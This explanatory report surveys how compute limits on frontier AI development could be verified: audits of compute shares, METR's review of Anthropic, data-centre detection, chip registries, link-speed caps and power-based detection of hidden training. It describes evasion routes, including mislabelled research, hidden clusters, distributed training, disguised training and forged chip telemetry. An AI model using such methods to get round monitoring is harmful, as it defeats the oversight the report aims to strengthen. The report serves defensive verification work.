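In the example, most of the compute freed by the cap goes to customers, which reduces the commercial loss. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In one scenario this cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and also cutting capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces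 results, which nobody has measured. Still, they suggest that a government might want to set a minimum for safety research as well as a maximum for capabilities research. A company trying to evade either rule would have an incentive to label capabilities work as safety work.

The main alternative to a cap is a waiting period like the one Amodei recommended. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better because it slows research immediately. They would ideally combine the two, since a waiting period has more effect in the long run. The choice matters less to the auditor, who needs much the same log for either policy. To check a waiting period, the auditor needs to know which model every internal job used and whether the company is getting the same research done through a model it sells to customers.

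The simplest rule of this kind is a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests enforcing one by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Auditors would no longer have to sort research projects into two classes, although companies can also use inference to generate training data.

### Which research advances capabilities

The hardest step is deciding which research counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen use a broad definition that includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Experiments with algorithms and data clearly count, as do generating training data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports this work. They admit that they cannot define the boundary crisply and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company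 cannot use the permitted compute to gain much capability.

That condition is hard to meet. A team might train a model to notice and admit its own mistakes in order to make it more honest, but a model that notices its mistakes is also a better programmer. Under the broad definition, this project competes for chips with ordinary capabilities research, so a company at its cap might drop it. A narrower definition would protect the project but would also let the company relabel much of its other work. Chip-hours are also a poor measure of what a company learns. A small safety experiment might reveal a better way to train every later model, and an auditor who read the experiment's code and datasets might not notice.

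Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that discussion of auditing is getting ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. Compute shares would partly address this, because companies would all report the same kind of figure and an auditor can count chip-hours. The capabilities share is still partly a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors could reach different figures.

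### How much error would remain

Dean and Larsen judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company under a 20% cap gains usable research time from every hour it mislabels, whereas a company that only has to report its research share has little to gain from lying. They worry most about companies misclassifying research or using outside compute, partly because a company can drift into either without explicitly deceiving anyone.

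They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. The estimate relies on their argument that these measures would work, because companies had not yet built the system and there were no audits to base it on. They also say they are "not very confident" in any particular detail of the proposal.

If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports spending 20% on capabilities research could really be spending 26%. An audit that accurate could tell whether a company had cut that share from 66% to 20%. To be sure that the true share was no more than 20%, a regulator would have to require a reported share of 14% or less. The error is far too large, though, for enforcing limits on individual training runs. An operator whose chips perform 10^28 FLOP a year could hide 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training within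 it, which is 600 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Even a perfect audit of the log would miss undeclared work, so Lifland wants auditors to also check for hidden compute. A company can keep work out of its log by renting chips or leaving the research to a partner. Lifland and colleagues warn that under SB 27, start-ups could do research with a large developer's models without any of it counting towards the developer's cap, and the results might get back to the developer. Auditors would need records from suppliers and partners to trace this work.

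California may also impose a cap before anyone independent can check compliance. SB 27's cap would start in April 2027, at a percentage legislators have not yet chosen, but the bill would not require independent verification of compute allocations until October 2028. The regulator would have no power to audit before then.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows what auditors can learn inside a company. METR was studying how fast AI research was accelerating, but it needed many of the same records as an audit of how Anthropic divided its compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the review from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of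 its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". METR saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

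METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

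This much uncertainty is a problem for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as the one in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but an estimate of two is not enough to show this when the true value could easily be 1.3. Anthropic resolved the question on November 10 by declaring in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

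The review uncovered something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviewers can also reject a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

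Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, even though one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration. Even Cotra, who was not on the project, had to work from the public version.

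A rival government would have little reason to accept a verdict on these terms, because it did not choose the evaluator and the company being evaluated decides which evidence to release. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would help the US government but not a foreign one. An audit of compute shares might need fewer redactions, because its result is a few percentages. But Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and an auditor would need a lot of both to justify the percentages.

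### The White House accord

The companies' existing commitments to hire auditors are much vaguer. On September 29, 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). They also promised strong internal controls and efforts to keep their AI from hacking into other systems. None of these reported commitments covers the size of training runs or the share of compute spent on research.

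The one-page accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have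 no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres other AI companies rent, have not signed.

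## Finding data centres, counting chips and inspecting how they are connected

An audit covers only the chips that a company declares. To rule out a large training run elsewhere, a verifier has to know where the rest of the world's AI chips are, or at least that no large group of them is missing. It can search for data centres or track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would do both but rely mainly on tracking chips, because few companies make them, secret data centres may be hard to spot, and operators can split training among many sites.

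*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten verification methods. A state can use the first five in the table without the consent of the state it is checking. The next three require access to that state's sites, and the last two require changes to the chips.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Small or concealed sites |
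| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false declarations | Sites with few and loyal staff |
| Electricity monitoring | Large, steady loads | Small sites; what the load is for |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips | Chips made at home; older stock |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases | Purchases through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips | Sites nobody suspects |
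| Chip factory inspections | How many new chips exist | Chips made earlier; secret factories |
| Inspections of AI developers | Unauthorised code and training records | Work at unregistered organisations |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have moved | Chips without the feature; faked locations |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Forbidden uses | Chips without the feature; altered chips |

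Wasil and colleagues give precedents for these methods but no detection rates. Researchers have since begun to measure the smallest site that some of these methods can detect.

### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre's cooling equipment is its most distinctive feature from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how this equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would stand out. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container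 with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The best measurement comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. False alarms also matter. If a program scanned 5 million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would have 500 false leads.

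Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the limit that the verifier has to enforce. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling seen from above | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 9.5 months |
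| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A single site too small for satellites to find reliably would need most of a year to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it could break the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty within days. These figures also hold only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

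Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has shown how much an outsider can find when operators are not hiding. Its tracker started with 13 of the largest American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find candidate sites through news, satellite images and earlier work, then study the images, building permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A treaty body would need to write down those steps so that both sides could repeat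 the analysis.

Electricity records have a similar lower limit on the size of data centre they can reveal. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. This is probably an undercount, but the number is small enough for a verifier to investigate each one. The verifier would also have to check cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, and factories that run continuously, because they draw steady power too. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and at that level a site is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

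A verifier usually needs the utility's cooperation to get these records. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says states will probably share them more readily than other intelligence, which is more sensitive. It also says that the transmission lines supplying a very large site are visible in satellite images, and that probably no large data centre today gets its power through buried lines.

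### Counting chips

Small data centres are hard to spot from their buildings, but inspectors can look for them by tracking chip sales. MIRI's draft would have inspectors obtain or spot-check several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Baker and colleagues would add the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment.

Public sources already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China in general, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden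 cluster. The bound is very loose, because most of the missing chips may well sit in small, lawful businesses that nobody has written about. It is also too high to rule out a large hidden training run, since a million H100s in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days.

A registry would narrow the gap. When a chip left the factory, its serial number, owner and location would be recorded, and the owner would then report every sale, move or breakdown. The supply chain is concentrated enough for this to work, since only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors who count those machines can estimate how many chips a factory could produce and compare this with the number it registered. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would work for new chips however low the compute threshold,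 and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

The registry would have to be very nearly complete. If it missed 0.1% of 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would be unaccounted for, enough to train the example model from the section on training compute in 69 days. Sampling from the registry can reveal that registered chips have gone missing, but it can't detect chips that were never registered. As with samples of declared work, 3,000 random checks would probably reveal the loss of 0.1% of registered chips. Operators would have to keep broken chips to show to inspectors, since otherwise every scrapped chip would look like a violation.

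Smugglers already get some chips past existing controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. If a registry stopped all further leaks, the verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But any chips it missed would become more useful to their owner each year. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, 1,000 hidden chips could do after two years what takes 36,000 today.

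### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. The verifier sends it a message from a server at a known place and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. An operator can add delay to make the chip seem farther off, but can't make the signal travel faster, so a server near the declared site can confirm that the chip is in the area.

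The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the permitted place, and MIRI warns that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, and that user may be renting it from another country.

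Nvidia, which sells most of the chips concerned, already offers free software called Fleet Intelligence that estimates a chip's location from signal delay and data reported by the server (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider export-control programme that will require companies outside the US that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Those chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, and the software's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which excludes the H100.

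The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. As drafted, it allows facility inspections, company statements, or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips.

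In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them, but Congress has not yet passed the package.

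These measures would help the US find out whether its exports have reached China. They would give China no information about chips in American data centres, and China has little reason to trust software that an American company runs for American auditors. Location checks could support a treaty only if both sides accepted the keys, servers and software.

### Informants and inspectors

People who work at a hidden data centre may know about it even when instruments can't detect it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It awards them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and paid $83 million to three people who reported Merrill Lynch. A state that runs a secret data centre can punish its staff or cut off their contact with the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. No one knows how often these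 methods would work, but they are probably less likely to expose small sites, which have fewer employees who could report them.

Inspectors can use today's technology to count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras that show whether chips leave after the count. Scher and Thiergart therefore think a verifier could start with these measures immediately. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors compare each building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms. Wasil and colleagues want a right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Without that right, inspectors might be unable to confirm a lead from a satellite or an informant.

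The amount of inspection work depends mostly on how small a site the agreement covers. If 50 teams each inspected one site a week, they could visit 1,325 data centres in about six months. Visiting 30,000 would take them more than 11 years.

### Limiting the size of a cluster and the speed of its links

Once inspectors have access, they can check whether the installation meets physical limits without examining what the chips compute. The simplest limit is on the number of chips connected together. MIRI's draft sets this at 16 H100s unless the operator declares the cluster and opens it to monitoring. A cluster of that size draws about 16 kilowatts, far too little to identify from satellite images or electricity records, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the registry and informants.

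Koopmanschap and Barten compare two proposals with higher thresholds. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose licensing clusters from 10^17 FLOP per second and banning them above 10^19, which correspond to 100 and 10,000 H100s at peak speed. Anthony Aguirre proposes limits ten times higher, equivalent to 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. Satellites could help to enforce both bans, but not the licensing rules.

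Inspectors can also limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything outside. Such a group can still be used to answer customers' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it can't easily join a large training run.

Training the example model requires far more communication between groups of chips than inference requires for text going in and out. The model has 400 billion weights. If each training step covers 20 million tokens, the run has a million steps of about six seconds each. After each step, every group has to share its adjustments to all the weights, which come to about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That requires a link of about a trillion bits per second. For inference, 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could generate about 64,000 tokens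 per second, or about 2 million bits per second of text. Prompts add to this, but the total is still a tiny fraction of what training requires.

| | Needed for inference | Needed for ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data leaving a group of 128 chips | About 2 million bits per second | About 1 trillion bits per second |
| Time to send it over a link of 100 million bits per second | Immediate | 18 hours for each 6-second step |

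With a cap of 100 million bits per second, the run would take about 2,000 years. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 also used link speed to decide which clusters to cover, but set the threshold at 100 billion bits per second, as Ansari notes. That threshold suits a reporting rule aimed at the biggest clusters but is a thousand times too high for this purpose.

A cap would hinder honest operators. Loading a new model of this size would take 18 hours, unless inspectors let staff carry it in on disks, and images and video need much more capacity than text. A cap would also still allow some computation that helps train models. A capped group could generate synthetic data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks for a model in training elsewhere, because these are also text. And 128 H100s with no outside help could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a treaty with MIRI's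 limit would need smaller groups or another check on what they do. MIRI would prefer chips that can only do inference. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but a determined state might still be able to train on them.

### Training across distant sites

The calculation above assumes that the groups share their adjustments after every step, but researchers have found ways to share them less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with the others'. In experiments with eight groups, this cut communication about 500-fold with no loss of quality, though the models had at most 400 million weights. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents.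 By the standard formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the example run. Both results are at least two years old, so they are a lower bound on what is possible today.

If the method worked equally well for the example model, eight sites with 2,500 H100s each could train it together. They would have to exchange 800 gigabytes about every 50 minutes, which takes 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which businesses can buy. The run would take 84 days instead of 69. Each site would draw about 2.5 MW, and Clymer's program found no site that small.

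A strict cap on link speed would work better. At 100 million bits per second, each exchange would still take 18 hours, and the run would last about four years. Compressing the data would shorten these times. But a cap applies only to sites that inspectors know about, and distributed training makes it easier to use sites they haven't found. An agreement therefore can't safely exempt small data centres.

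*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its plan on the assumption that developers can train across many sites with hardly any loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The paper concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One version of the plan requires special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to check the computations.

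## Detecting training from power draw and chip readings

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still don't know whether those chips are training a model or serving customers. Power draw can help them tell, because training loads a chip differently from inference. A meter can record the difference without exposing code, data or weights.

### The physical trace of training

Each training step begins with a forward pass, the same computation that inference uses. The backward pass, which finds each weight's share of the error, takes about twice as much computation, and the optimiser then updates the weights. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can spread this extra energy over time but can't avoid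 it without giving up the training.

The timing of a chip's power draw is better evidence of training than its total energy use, since serving three times as many tokens as were trained on would use just as much energy. During the optimiser update, a chip mostly moves weights to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so its power dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip was the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

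In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange their adjustments. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly during such a pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026), and the draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Power companies can detect swings of this size. The American utility Dominion recorded one that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, until a year of measurements showed that the computing work was causing it.

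Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested whether a verifier could use power draw and chip readings to catch hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into chips, while Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on a chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe with a different detection method. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre.

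| Study | Where it measures | Readings per second | Hardware | Largest model trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors in the chip | 1 | Nine Nvidia chip models, at most 8 chips together | 70 billion weights |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Chip's power cable | 10 million | One H200 | 21 billion weights |
| Kimpson | Chip's power cable | 200,000 | One H200 | 168 million weights |
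| Kimpson and colleagues | Data centre's power supply | 20 | Simulation | None at this scale |

None of the physical experiments comes near the size of the example run from earlier sections, which used 20,000 chips to train a model with 400 billion active weights.

### Sensors inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips report while running: power, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

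They cut the recordings into short windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. With 30-second windows, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is too high for a verifier to act on a single 30-second window. A chip that only served customers for a day would produce 2,880 windows, and about 88 of them would be wrongly flagged as training. Waiting for several flags in a row would help, but less than if errors were independent, because one unusual kind of permitted work could cause many false alarms in a row.

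Detecting training requires following the readings over time, because a snapshot is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 configurations that did no training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. Patterns over time also carried over well to new hardware. The forest, when fitted to eight chip models and tested on the ninth, classified undisguised work correctly at least 99.4% of the time.

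Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to hide training and then refitted the classifier to catch them, which produced 20 families of strategies. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed some of these completely, but once it had examples of a strategy, it caught it every time. Because a real operator would try something the verifier had never seen, Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of the fitting.

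| Unseen strategies | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Average for strategies designed without a copy of the classifier | 95.2% |
| Strategies spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |
| Strategies designed with a copy of the previous classifier | 43–87% |

The second row is the most relevant to large training runs. These need many chips, which must communicate a lot, and an operator would also have to disguise that communication. But those strategies date from the fourth round, before the evader had a copy of the classifier. A state might well obtain a copy, and under an agreement between rivals it might insist on inspecting one.

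Some disguises also increased power use outside the chip, which the chip's own sensors did not register. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's readings with those of a wall-socket meter on one desktop computer. Ordinary AI and scientific work added 68 to 80 watts outside the chip, but four of the disguises added 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but on today's chips an operator can falsify them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if the hardware stops the operator from altering the readings at their source, swapping them for others on the way to the verifier,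 or replacing the monitoring software.

Monfared and colleagues looked for a measurement that would work without trusted hardware. The verifier sends the chip a randomly chosen puzzle and times the reply, which should be late if the chip is busy with other work or has been replaced by a slower one. They tested puzzles that load different parts of the chip, including one built on the matrix multiplications that make up most AI work. They present the results as rough indicators of use, not proof. A late reply shows that the chip was busy but not that it was training, and solving the puzzles uses power and computing time.

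### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid forged readings by using its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier, again a random forest, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been fitted to.

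Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still 94.6% when the sampling rate was cut from ten million readings a second to 38,000. Cheaper instruments might therefore be good enough.

They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised with four strategies, and tested each strategy with a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the strategies, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip of an optimiser update raised detection of the fourth strategy to at least 98%. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set it.

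On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report a slowdown, the hiding strategies reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. A reduction of that size would lengthen the example run from 69 days to between 96 and 225 on the same chips, giving the verifier more time to notice. An operator with spare chips could use more of them instead of training for longer.

A verifier would not need a probe on every chip, because a large run uses many chips. If a hidden run used 20,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, probes on 30 randomly chosen chips would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.8^30) of covering at least one chip in the run, as long as the operator couldn't tell which chips had probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need to be on site more or less continuously and to protect the probes from tampering. Their experiment used a single H200, so it doesn't show how much the signal varies from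 one H200 to another.

### Comparing the signal with recorded permitted work

Both classifiers depend on examples of violations. The verifier has to train models itself, disguise the training in every way it can think of, and hope that the results carry over to the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative in their 2024 study of verification. The operator declares what it will run, and the verifier records the signal of that work on the operator's own chips, then treats any departure from the recordings as suspicious. This method needs no examples of training, and an operator who wants to hide training must closely imitate the declared work instead of just looking unlike training.

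Kimpson tested this idea on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text, and idling. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of this work. The model gives each five-second window a higher score the more easily it can be separated from the recorded work. Kimpson then used a second set of recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of its windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

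The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training, the shortest about five seconds long, in a day of declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated text for less than half an hour, with no false alarms. A test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour during text generation. Kimpson had no separate recordings of prompt reading to test.

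For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to examples of training on the same chip. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the half hour of text generation. This test favoured the classifier because it was fitted and tested on the same chip. Kimpson also applied the two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings. The one fitted to disguised training detected all three runs of the hardest kind of disguise, but also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those permitted windows, but missed the hardest run entirely. A verifier could not have known in advance which of these errors a classifier would make.

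| | Classifier fitted to violations | Comparison with permitted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the verifier needs first | Examples of training, ideally disguised in many ways | Recordings of all declared work on the operator's chips |
| What an alarm means | The work looks like training | The work is not what the operator declared |
| New kind of permitted work | May pass, or may look like training | Sets off the alarm until the verifier records it |
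| Main weakness | Disguises or permitted work missing from the examples | Bad recordings |

The verifier's response should depend on which method raised the alarm, because the two alarms mean different things. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the comparison with permitted work was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. An operator that changed its software or fixed a fault in a hurry could therefore set off alarms without breaking the agreement. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry but is not yet a finding of guilt.

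The comparison also requires more of the operator. It suits a building that runs a few stable services, where the list of permitted work is short. A company that serves dozens of models under changing load would have to declare and record far more, and Kimpson did not test how well the method performs as the list grows. Even with one small model, the score ranges overlapped slightly. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

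### Bad recordings and corrupted references

The recordings of permitted work come from hardware the operator controls, so an operator who wants to cheat has a reason to interfere with them. Kimpson distinguishes failures the verifier would notice from those it would not.

If the verifier forgets to record some of the declared work, the monitor raises so many false alarms that it is useless, but the verifier soon notices the mistake. When the recordings left out prompt reading, the check flagged every window of prompt reading. When they included only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

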